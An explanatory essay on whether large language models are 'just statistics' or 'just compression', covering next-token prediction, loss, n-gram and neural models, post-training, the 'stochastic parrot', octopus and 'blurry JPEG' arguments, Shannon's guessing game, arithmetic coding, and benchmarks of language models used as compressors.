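# Are large language models merely statistics or compression, and does learning resemble compression?

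## What are language models, statistics and compression?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies build them by adjusting a very large neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units, until its probabilities fit an enormous amount of existing text. Because this procedure uses little besides text and probabilities, critics often call the result "just statistics". Others call it "just compression", because fitting probabilities to text is closely related mathematically to storing text in less space. Both words have technical meanings, most of them simple.

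### Tokens and probabilities

Software first cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. In English a token is usually a whole word, often with the space before it, though many words split into pieces. Words in other languages split more. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Tokens can also represent things other than language. In the written record of a chess game, each move can be a token, and a model can predict the next move just as it would predict the next word.

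Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain a few hundred thousand. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a distribution over the next token. For the opening "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example with only four possible words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Next-token prediction means producing such a distribution repeatedly as the text grows.

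A program can use the same model to write text, such as an essay or a piece of software. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the probabilities for the next token.

### Surprisal and loss

Improving a predictor requires a way to score it. Counting correct guesses is too crude, since a model that gave the right word a probability of 0.4 did better than one that gave it 0.01, even if both had some other word as their favourite. Researchers use the surprisal of what happened:

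surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and surprisal is measured in bits. The surprisal is 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 3 bits if p was 1/8. Three is also the number of binary digits needed to name one of eight horses equally likely to win a race. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In the toy example, "all" has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6.

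The logarithm is practical because it turns products into sums. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 have a joint probability of 1/16, and their surprisals of 1 bit and 3 bits add up to 4 bits. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the average surprisal, which is the loss, also called cross-entropy. Engineers usually compute it with natural logarithms, as Jurafsky and Martin do. This changes the unit (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits) but doesn't change the ranking of models.

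Training means lowering the loss. The network's parameters are numbers that determine what its arithmetic units do with their inputs, and they start out more or less random. The training program runs the network on a stretch of text and computes the loss. For every parameter, it then calculates how steeply a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. No one has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position.

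No one writes rules of grammar or a list of facts into the network either. Anything it comes to contain about them at this stage enters through the adjustments. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the range of what this can include with sentences that lack their last word. Giving a high probability to the missing word in "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic, and doing the same for "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes a fact about literature. If "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the training text, the network will pick up that association in the same way.

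A model could also lower its loss by memorizing the training text, so researchers measure the loss on a test set, which is text they kept out of training.

### A table of counts and a learned function

Statistics, in its simplest form, means estimating probabilities by counting how often things happened, and the simplest language models do this. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each candidate followed the last few tokens in the training text. The n is the length of the sequences counted, so a 4-gram model uses three tokens to predict a fourth.

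Suppose the training text includes the sentence "I have to make sure that the cat gets fed", an example from *Neural Networks*, a chapter of the same textbook. A 4-gram model estimates

P(fed | the cat gets) = count of "the cat gets fed" ÷ count of "the cat gets"

If the phrase appears only once in the training text, the model gives "fed" a probability of 1 ÷ 1, which means certainty. Training this model means filling in a table of such counts.

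Suppose the model now has to predict the word after "I forgot to make sure that the dog gets". If "the dog gets fed" appears nowhere in the training text, its count is zero, so the model gives "fed" a probability of zero and the surprisal is infinite. Some practical n-gram models avoid this by shifting a little probability from sequences in the table to sequences that are missing from it. Others fall back on a shorter context, which would help here because "gets fed" is in the table. But a model that uses only "gets" as context gives "fed" the same probability after "the dog gets" as after "the parcel gets".

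Longer contexts improve predictions, up to a point. Jurafsky and Martin report a comparison of three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on a separate 1.5 million. Converted into bits, the loss per word was about 9.9 for a model that used only the overall frequency of each word, 7.4 for one that also used the previous word, and 6.8 for one that used the previous two.

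But the table grows too large for any possible supply of text to fill. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, counting punctuation marks, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which never occur. A 4-gram model built from Shakespeare therefore has little text for each three-word context, and it mostly repeats its source. After "It cannot be", it has only six possible continuations. One of the sentences that Jurafsky and Martin generated from it, "It cannot be but so", comes straight from *King John*.

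A neural network keeps no table of sequences. It computes its probabilities from the input by a fixed series of steps, and in the small network that *Neural Networks* describes the steps are easy to follow:

1. The network replaces each of the last three words with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that word.
2. It joins the three lists into one long list and multiplies this by a grid of weights.
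3. It passes each result through a simple non-linear function, without which any stack of such layers would collapse into a single one.
4. It multiplies by a second grid of weights, which yields a score for every word in the vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities.

The parameters are the embeddings and the weights, and training adjusts them all to lower the loss. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, so training tends to give them similar embeddings. The network therefore receives similar numbers for "the dog gets" and "the cat gets", and produces similar probabilities for the next word. This is how it can give "fed" a high probability after "the dog gets" even if the training text never contained that phrase.

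Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) proposed this approach in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* to address the sparseness of n-gram tables. They noted that a test sentence is likely to differ from every sentence in the training text. With learned embeddings, each training sentence also affects the probabilities of a vast number of similar sentences.

Since the arithmetic works on any input, a neural network can give a probability for any context, including ones that no one has ever written. That probability can be poor, because two words can have similar embeddings but differ in a way that affects which word comes next. Networks also need far more computation to run than tables of counts, and they are much harder to inspect. Anyone can look up why an n-gram model favoured "fed", whereas the reason in a large network is spread across a great many multiplications.

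Today's large models use the transformer, a more elaborate design introduced in 2017. It can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, while the small network takes three words. Like the small network, it is a learned function trained to lower the same loss. N-gram models and transformers are both statistical models in the broad sense, since both get their probabilities from data, but they differ in what they compute to produce those probabilities.

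### Base models and post-trained models

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it often writes a continuation that doesn't answer it. Kelsey Piper gives an example in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 article in the magazine The Argument. Piper gave the base version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the words "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with a made-up account of a president who resigned under fire and later won election to Congress.

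GPT-2 is a weak model, which helps explain the invented history, but its failure to answer has a different cause. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on instruction-following with GPT models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, because lists of similar requests exist and one item on such a list makes another likely.

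Post-training consists of the later stages of training, which turn a base model into an assistant or a problem solver. It commonly begins with instruction tuning, in which developers continue to lower the model's loss, now on instructions paired with suitable responses, and count only the response tokens. In the next stage, preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model generates solutions, a program checks them, and training makes successful solutions more probable.

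Pretraining adjusts a base model's parameters to lower surprisal on existing text. Post-training then adjusts them toward responses that evaluators preferred and solutions that passed the check. The model still outputs a distribution over the next token. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes both the training aim and the output of a base model, but only the output and part of the training of an assistant.

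### Lossless and lossy compression

Compressing data means writing it in fewer bits. Compression is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly, as with a ZIP file. When a phrase repeats in a document, the ZIP program can replace the repeat with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence, and it gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. People need lossless compression for contracts and software, where a single wrong character can matter.

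Lossy compression makes a file smaller by giving up exact recovery of the original. JPEG, for example, describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then records the fine ones only roughly because the eye hardly notices them. The decompressed picture looks like the original, but many of its pixels differ slightly, and no later processing can restore the lost detail with certainty.

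Language models relate to both lossless and lossy compression. A model's probabilities can drive a lossless compressor, which uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones, so lower surprisal means a smaller file. The parameters look more like the product of lossy compression, because after training on trillions of tokens, the model can reproduce some passages word for word, others only roughly, and a great deal not at all.

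The connection between prediction and compression is older than these systems. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a passage of English letter by letter, telling them the right letter whenever they missed. Jurafsky and Martin describe the game as a way to study how much information English contains, a question that grew out of Shannon's work on information theory and data compression. In the sample they print, the guesser mostly goes wrong near the beginnings of words and gets the other letters right. They describe training a base model as much the same game, with a network as the guesser and its parameters adjusted after misses.

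### Two questions

One question is whether "statistics" or "compression" fully describes large language models, or leaves something important about them unexplained. Nobody disputes that the models get their probabilities from data, or that their predictions can be used to compress files.

The other question is whether learning from data, by a network, a scientist or a child, is itself a kind of compression, in which the learner finds a shorter way to write the data down. Answering it would not settle the dispute about language models, because someone could hold that all learning is compression and still think that the word "compression" leaves out most of what is worth knowing about a particular learner.

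## What do people mean by "just statistics" or "just compression"?

When someone calls a large language model "just statistics" or "just compression", the word "just" can carry any of four claims:

- The model only predicts words. This concerns what its developers trained it to do.
- It works only from which words tend to occur together. This concerns the mechanism that training produced.
- It handles the forms of words without any link to the things they refer to. This concerns meaning.
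- It only stores its sources and gives them back in blurred form. This concerns copying.

Critics often switch between these meanings within a sentence, but a system can fit some of them and not others, as some simple cases show.

| System | Trained only to predict text | Works only from co-occurrence | Form without reference | Only stores and blurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model of Shakespeare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
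| 2-gram model of Shakespeare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network that learned to add from written sums | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Network that captions new photographs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Photocopier | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2-gram model looks only at the previous word, so it joins word pairs from Shakespeare into sentences he never wrote. For the adding network, which is imaginary, suppose that training on millions of lines such as "245 + 821 = 1066" led it to add column by column and carry the 1. It would get new sums right because it adds, even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol and its training data contained only symbols.

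### It only predicts words

Tyler Austin Harper's *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, a 2025 article in The Atlantic, makes a typical "just statistics" claim. Harper says that language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and that they will never understand anything. Kelsey Piper, who quotes the article in The Argument, replies that this describes only the first stage of training. Today's chatbots also go through post-training, which Piper credits with almost all of their intelligent behaviour. A reader commenting below Piper's article answered that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, and that nearly all the information comes from the base model.

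Piper and the reader mean different things by "predict". A base model's probabilities estimate what comes next in text like its training text. After reinforcement learning, they no longer estimate anything about existing text and only determine how often the model will write each word. The reader is right that the model still outputs a probability for each possible next word, and Piper is right that reinforcement learning doesn't train it to predict text.

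Neither shows where the ability comes from. The phrase "shifts the distribution" covers everything from a change of tone to a change from wrong answers to right ones. Even a program that never made a mistake would differ from a base model only in its distribution of outputs.

Piper also asks why models can write very unlikely text on request if they can only produce the likeliest text. This argument is weaker, because strange sentences are what usually follows a request for strange sentences, so a good enough pure predictor would write them too. Piper's reports of Claude's behaviour are more telling. Claude, Anthropic's model, installed GPT-2 on Piper's laptop within five minutes of being asked. In another window it was modifying a video game, and when the game crashed, it found the screenshot of the error and fixed the fault. These examples don't show how Claude works inside, but they count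 against the inference that a system that only predicts words can't do much.

Scott Alexander concedes more to the critics, but in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that they confuse what shaped a system with what the system computes. Evolution shaped people's brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is doing maths, not thinking about reproduction.

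Alexander also points to predictive coding, or predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. On this view, a child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If being shaped by prediction ruled out real thought, it would rule out real thought in people too.

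The comparison is looser than this suggests. Predictive coding is a theory about the brain, and neuroscientists still argue over how much it explains, whereas engineers wrote next-token prediction into the training program. A child reaches for things, drops them and sees what happens, while a base model has no effect on the text it learns from. The people who wrote that text had already sorted the world into things worth naming. Hunger, pain and pleasure also shape what a child learns, along with any prediction errors. Alexander himself calls the analogy very close but not exact.

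Alexander's point about levels still holds, because the example of evolution is enough to support it. But training a system by prediction proves neither that it understands anything nor that it doesn't. Alexander also supposes that the inside of a model probably looks like a world model, as the inside of a person's head does. Only evidence from inside the models could support that claim.

The linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", rejects the comparison with brains altogether. In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she quotes a 2022 tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", and reads it as an attempt to blunt a damaging description. She points out that thinkers have long described the mind in terms of the machinery of their day. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machines, and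 Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she listed the computational metaphor among the ways AI research and marketing dehumanise people. This history is a good reason not to take the computational metaphor for granted, but it doesn't show that the metaphor is wrong. Experiments can address whether brains learn by predicting their input.

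### It only uses word co-occurrence

Bender also suggests that people who report that a model reasons may be misreading a system that models the distribution of word forms in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words. She is right that a good test score doesn't show how the system got it. But "modelling the distribution of word forms" names a task. A table of counts performs that task, and so would the network that learned to add, so the phrase doesn't rule out reasoning as a way to do it.

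In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) call ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and contrast it with the human mind, which looks for explanations. In their example, "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. They argue that machine learning is limited to description and prediction and does not propose causal mechanisms or physical laws.

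They draw two testable consequences. One concerns the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. A learner that goes by surface resemblance might compare it with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other, and conclude that John won't talk to someone or other. They wrote that such programs "may well" make this mistake. Today's leading chatbots interpret the sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence because Chomsky used it in the 1980s and linguists have discussed it in print ever since, so a model could have learned the answer from those discussions. New sentences with the same structure are a better test.

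The other consequence, according to Chomsky and colleagues, is that these programs learn languages no human community could speak as easily as possible human languages, while children can learn only languages with a certain kind of structure. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on versions of it with unnatural word orders or rules. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This contradicts the claim of equal ease for these models, but it doesn't show that they can explain anything.

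Researchers can also examine a model's mechanism directly. Alexander describes an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, since the line break is itself a token. Claude tracks how many characters it has used on the current line, whereas a program that worked only from co-occurrence would rely on which words tend to come before a break. Claude represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through a six-dimensional space, and it compares the count with the expected line length by an operation that amounts to rotating one such curve against another.

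That is measurement and comparison, and training by next-token prediction produced it. It refutes the claim that language models contain nothing except associations between words. But it is one narrow skill. A network could count characters exactly and still answer questions about economics from loose association, so the claim about mechanism may well be true of a model for some tasks and false for others.

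### It has form without reference

The best-known argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Bender and her fellow linguist Alexander Koller. It takes the form of a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies very accurately.
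3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because there have been many similar exchanges.
4. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions, and asks how B's own catapult turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build anything. It may get away with a vague compliment, but only because A reads a meaning into it.
5. A bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus has nothing useful to send.

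Bender and Koller conclude that a learner given only form can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. These intents are what speakers want to get across, and they concern something outside language.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopted this conclusion in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of their paper is about the risks of ever larger models, including their environmental impact and the prejudices in their training text. The famous phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance, comes from a passage on why people find the output coherent. They write that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". This definition combines three of the claims, about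 co-occurrence, meaning and copying.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that the text a model generates can't be grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a fair reason to doubt that a base model intends to communicate, but a poor reason to deny that it has a model of the world. A network might build one from text if that helped with prediction, and the contents of the training data don't reveal whether it did.

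They also had experimental evidence. Earlier language models had scored well on tests of understanding, but their scores collapsed when researchers altered the questions to remove accidental clues to the answers. Those experiments showed that particular systems of the late 2010s had relied on shortcuts in particular tests.

SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, makes several objections to the octopus argument. One is that the octopus should fail at new practical problems, and models don't. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, apparently trained on text alone, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, so that they could carry the laptop. A model trained on much of the web has far more information than an octopus that has overheard two people's messages, because many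 people online describe ropes, bears and eggs.

Another objection is that the argument is circular. If meaning by definition involves something outside language, and the training data contain only language, then the conclusion is already in the premises, and Gyges calls it trivially true. But those premises aren't enough, because a learner can infer things that are absent from its data if they leave traces there. Astronomers, for example, learn what stars are made of from light alone. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the forms of language carry too little information about what speakers mean by them. The octopus story is meant to make that premise plausible, and the premise can be tested against evidence.

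Gyges's most effective reply uses a concession by Bender and Koller. They allowed that a learner might acquire meaning if its data also contained some grounding, that is, some connection between the words and what they are about. Their example was a collection of Java programs that includes unit tests, which check whether a piece of code does what it should. These tests would give a learner partial grounding in what Java means. Developers now train models by running the code and checking the proofs that the models write, and many models also learn from images and sound. Gyges concludes that Bender and Koller's argument hasn't applied to any major model since 2023.

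This overstates the case a little. DeepSeek's R1, one of the leading models of early 2025, worked only with text, although it too learned from automatically checked answers. Bender and Koller also allowed that meaning could be learned only to the extent that the extra data represent what speakers intend. A test suite links the word "sort" to a list that ends up in order, but it does nothing for "coconut", which a photograph might help with, or for "grief". Such data ground some words and not others, so whether a model has form without reference depends on the particular words and training data.

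This reply does not apply to part of the original claim. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest distinguishing real communicative intent from a program that merely steers its output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A law that made companies liable for their chatbots' statements would change this accountability, but more training on images would not.

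The metaphor still has defenders who accept that the models work. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, calls it a near-perfect description while acknowledging that millions of people obviously find the output useful. It objects to the models in schools precisely because their usefulness spares students the effort by which they would learn. "Stochastic" fits because the program draws its words by chance, and "parrot" fits, according to the essay, because there is no conscious living creature inside the machine. The second reason is a claim about consciousness, which is separate from all four. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell also criticised the essay for calling them AI skeptics and for suggesting that they had meant the phrase to be derogatory.

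### It stores and blurs its sources

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang popularized the claim about copying. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a German building firm whose photocopier altered a floor plan. The plan labelled three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for parts of the page that looked similar, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one. Because the wrong labels were sharp, readers had no smudge to warn them of the error.

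Chiang thinks ChatGPT similarly keeps much of the information on the web, throws away the exact words, and fills the gaps with fluent text. On this view, the things it makes up are like the false room sizes and shouldn't surprise anyone. The analogy also explains why the model looks clever. A student who puts an idea in their own words seems to have understood it, so people are impressed when a program paraphrases, though they wouldn't be if it quoted.

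Chiang acknowledges that compression can involve understanding. The best way to shrink a file of a million sums would be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could rebuild the file and do any other sum as well. He asks whether GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had done this. It nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits it was right only 10% of the time, and its errors suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. Most of its correct answers appear nowhere on the web, so it hadn't memorised them. Chiang thinks it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

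This was a good argument about GPT-3, based on evidence about the mechanism rather than on the word "compression". It doesn't apply to later models, which do five-digit sums easily. Chiang also goes too far when he says that a search for an exact quotation would never succeed. Two years earlier, Bender, Gebru and colleagues had cited work in which researchers got a language model to reproduce personal details from its training data word for word, and found they could extract more from larger models.

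*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply published within a week on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In this account, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the model adds fresh randomness when it writes, so a new sentence isn't a damaged copy of an old one. This fits wording and style, where many versions would have done equally well, better than it fits facts. Only one year is correct for an obscure battle, so a model that has lost it and supplies another makes the same kind of error as the photocopier.

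Chiang wrote that his analogy would no longer apply if models ever produced text good enough to train new models on. A JPEG gets worse each time you save it, so he predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep ChatGPT's text out of the training data for GPT-4. Developers now routinely train models on model-written text, such as checked solutions to mathematics problems in reinforcement learning, so his condition is at least partly met. But checking adds information that wasn't in the model, namely which of its answers are right, and saving a JPEG again adds nothing similar. The success of this method therefore doesn't show that models could improve by training on their own unchecked text.

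### When the word "just" can be tested

An accurate description doesn't always support the conclusion that people draw from it. In *the future of everything is lies*, aphyr calls a language model "a pile of linear algebra applied to an input vector". That is roughly accurate, and aphyr sensibly concludes that the model will return something for every input, which helps explain why models tend to answer when they should admit that they don't know.

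Other people conclude from the same description that a model can't reason. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. To support the conclusion, someone would also have to show that no system fitting the description can reason.

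Sometimes a model's design shows what it can't do. A 2-gram model predicts each word from only the word before it, so it makes the same predictions after "the dog gets" as after "the parcel gets". "It's just a 2-gram model" is therefore an excellent reason to expect it to fail when the next word depends on the noun. Nobody has a comparable proof ruling out reasoning in large transformers, so the claim about their mechanism has to rest on experiments.

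Some experiments change a problem in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the problem mentions that five of Sunday's were smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, but a solver that relies on how such problems usually look may subtract the five. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this. The result applies to those models, and testing newer ones requires new variations, because published problems soon end up in training text. It would also help to give people the same problems, since irrelevant numbers mislead them too.

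Researchers can test whether a model is copying by searching its training data for the passages it produces. The claim that a model lacks meaning is harder to test, because someone first has to name something a system without reference couldn't do. Bender and Koller did so with their examples of the catapult and the bear. Their defenders can answer that good advice about bears is still only form. The claim may then remain true by definition, but it no longer gives a reason to expect a model to fail at anything.

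## Why does predicting the next symbol amount to compressing?

Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer sequences of dots and dashes for rare letters such as Q. This makes messages faster to send than if every letter took equally long. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, generalized this idea. He treated a source of messages, such as written English, as a process that picks one symbol after another with certain probabilities, and worked out how short a code for its messages can be.

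In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. With codes of equal length, each of the four letters would take 2 bits. Shannon instead encodes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, so the number of bits for each letter equals its surprisal, and the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 bits. The receiver can tell where each letter ends because no code word is the beginning of another.

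The average surprisal under the true probabilities is the entropy of the source:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

By Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy, but codes for long enough messages can come arbitrarily close to it.

The limit exists because short code words are scarce. Once 0 stands for A, no other code word may begin with 0, so A has used up half of all possible binary strings. In general, a code word of k bits uses up a share of 2⁻ᵏ, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. Probabilities obey the same rule, so choosing code lengths amounts to choosing probabilities. For example, a 3-bit code word suits a symbol with probability 1/8. Because the total is limited, a code can shorten some messages only by lengthening others, which reduces the average length if the shortened ones come up more often.

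### A person as the predictor

An encoder needs good probabilities to get near the limit. In Shannon's day, tables of letter and word frequencies covered only very short stretches of text. For longer stretches, Shannon relied on people in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), because they implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language.

In one round of Shannon's guessing game, the player got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Shannon wrote the passage out again with a dash for every correct guess, which left only the 40 missed letters. An "identical twin" of the player, someone who guesses in exactly the same way, could restore the whole text from this version. The twin guesses the first letter, keeps the guess if there is a dash, and otherwise replaces it with the letter shown. The twin then has the same text to go on as the player had, and so will make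 the same next guess. The game is therefore a form of lossless compression that uses a person as the predictor.

In another version, players kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. One player needed a single guess for 79 of 102 symbols and more than five guesses for only eight. From such counts he calculated bounds on the entropy of English, which he could compare with the values from frequency tables:

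| What the prediction takes into account | Bits per letter (spaces count as letters) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 27 equally likely symbols | 4.76 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 |
| How common each word is | 2.14 |
| The previous 100 letters, as used by a person | Between 0.6 and 1.3 |

The last row rests on a small sample from a single book, a biography of Thomas Jefferson, but a later study supports it. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the game with four open language models on text from the web. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so words from several pages back still help to predict the next one. Poems took more bits to encode than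 web pages or Wikipedia articles, and the improvement from longer context seemed to level off for poems.

### Arithmetic coding

Most probabilities don't correspond to a whole number of bits. A token with probability 0.8 has a surprisal of only 0.32 bits, but would take at least 1 bit if every token had its own code word. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this waste by giving a single code word to the whole message.

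Each possible message corresponds to a segment of the line from 0 to 1. Suppose the only symbols are A, B and C, and the message is ABC. The encoder starts with the whole line and does the following for each symbol:

1. It runs the model on the symbols so far and divides the current segment among A, B and C, in that order, in proportion to their probabilities.
2. It keeps the piece that belongs to the symbol that really comes next.

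| Next symbol | Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Segment kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.1 |

Each step multiplies the width by the symbol's probability, so the final width is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, which is the probability the model assigned to the whole message.

The encoder now identifies this segment in binary. The first digit picks the left half of the line (0) or the right half (1), the second digit picks a half of that half, and so on. The digits 0110 pick the stretch from 0.375 to 0.4375, which lies entirely within the final segment, so the encoder sends those four digits.

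The decoder runs the same model and repeats the same divisions. The number 0.375 lies in A's piece of the line, so the first symbol is A. The decoder runs the model on A, divides the segment from 0 to 0.5, and finds the number in B's piece. The third division gives C. The decoder also needs a signal to stop, such as a special end symbol added by the encoder. Like Shannon's twins, the encoder and decoder need exactly the same model. Even a tiny difference in rounding between two computers can put the number in the wrong piece and garble the rest of the message.

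With k digits, the encoder can specify any of 2ᵏ equal stretches of the line, so pointing to a segment of width w takes about −log₂ w digits. For a width of 0.1 this is 3.3 bits, the sum of the three surprisals (1, 0.32 and 2). The actual code took 4 bits because the encoder must use a whole number of digits and the stretches don't line up exactly with the segment. This overhead never exceeds 2 bits, since a stretch at most half as wide as the segment always fits inside it. The overhead occurs only once per message, regardless of length.

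A model that gave every symbol a probability of 1/3 would end with a segment of width 1/27, which takes about 4.8 bits to encode. The better predictions save about 1.4 bits on this message, but they would have used more bits on others. If the message had started with AC, those two symbols would have taken 4.3 bits, compared with 3.2 under uniform guessing.

### Loss as the size of a file

Since surprisals add up, if a model has a loss of L bits per token on a text of N tokens, the text compresses to N × L bits, plus at most 2. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) points out that researchers can therefore calculate a model's compression rate from its loss, without building the encoder. For instance, of the n-gram models that Jurafsky and Martin compared, the weakest would compress the *Wall Street Journal* test text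 to about 1.9 megabytes and the best to about 1.3.

Training a base model lowers its loss, so the model could compress text like its training text into a smaller file. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues argue in *Language Modeling is Compression* (2023), developers who minimise the loss are already training for maximum compression, even if they never compress anything.

The loss can't fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable. If the true probabilities are p and the model's are q, the expected code length is

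−Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per symbol that result from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only if q equals p. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the coin is fair, encoding heads takes 0.15 bits and encoding tails takes 3.3. The average is about 1.7 bits per toss, while simply writing down the results would take 1, so the model's confident but mistaken predictions make the file longer.

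### Language models as compressors of text, images and sound

Delétang and colleagues connected an arithmetic coder to existing language models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with up to 70 billion parameters. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. Chinchilla was trained on web text, code and books, so they converted the pixels and sound samples into characters and fed these to the model in chunks of 2,048 bytes. For comparison, they ran gzip, a general-purpose compressor, and two specialised ones, PNG for images and FLAC for sound. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, without counting the size of the model.

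| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |

The same paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, without explaining the difference. Chinchilla compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC on either set of figures.

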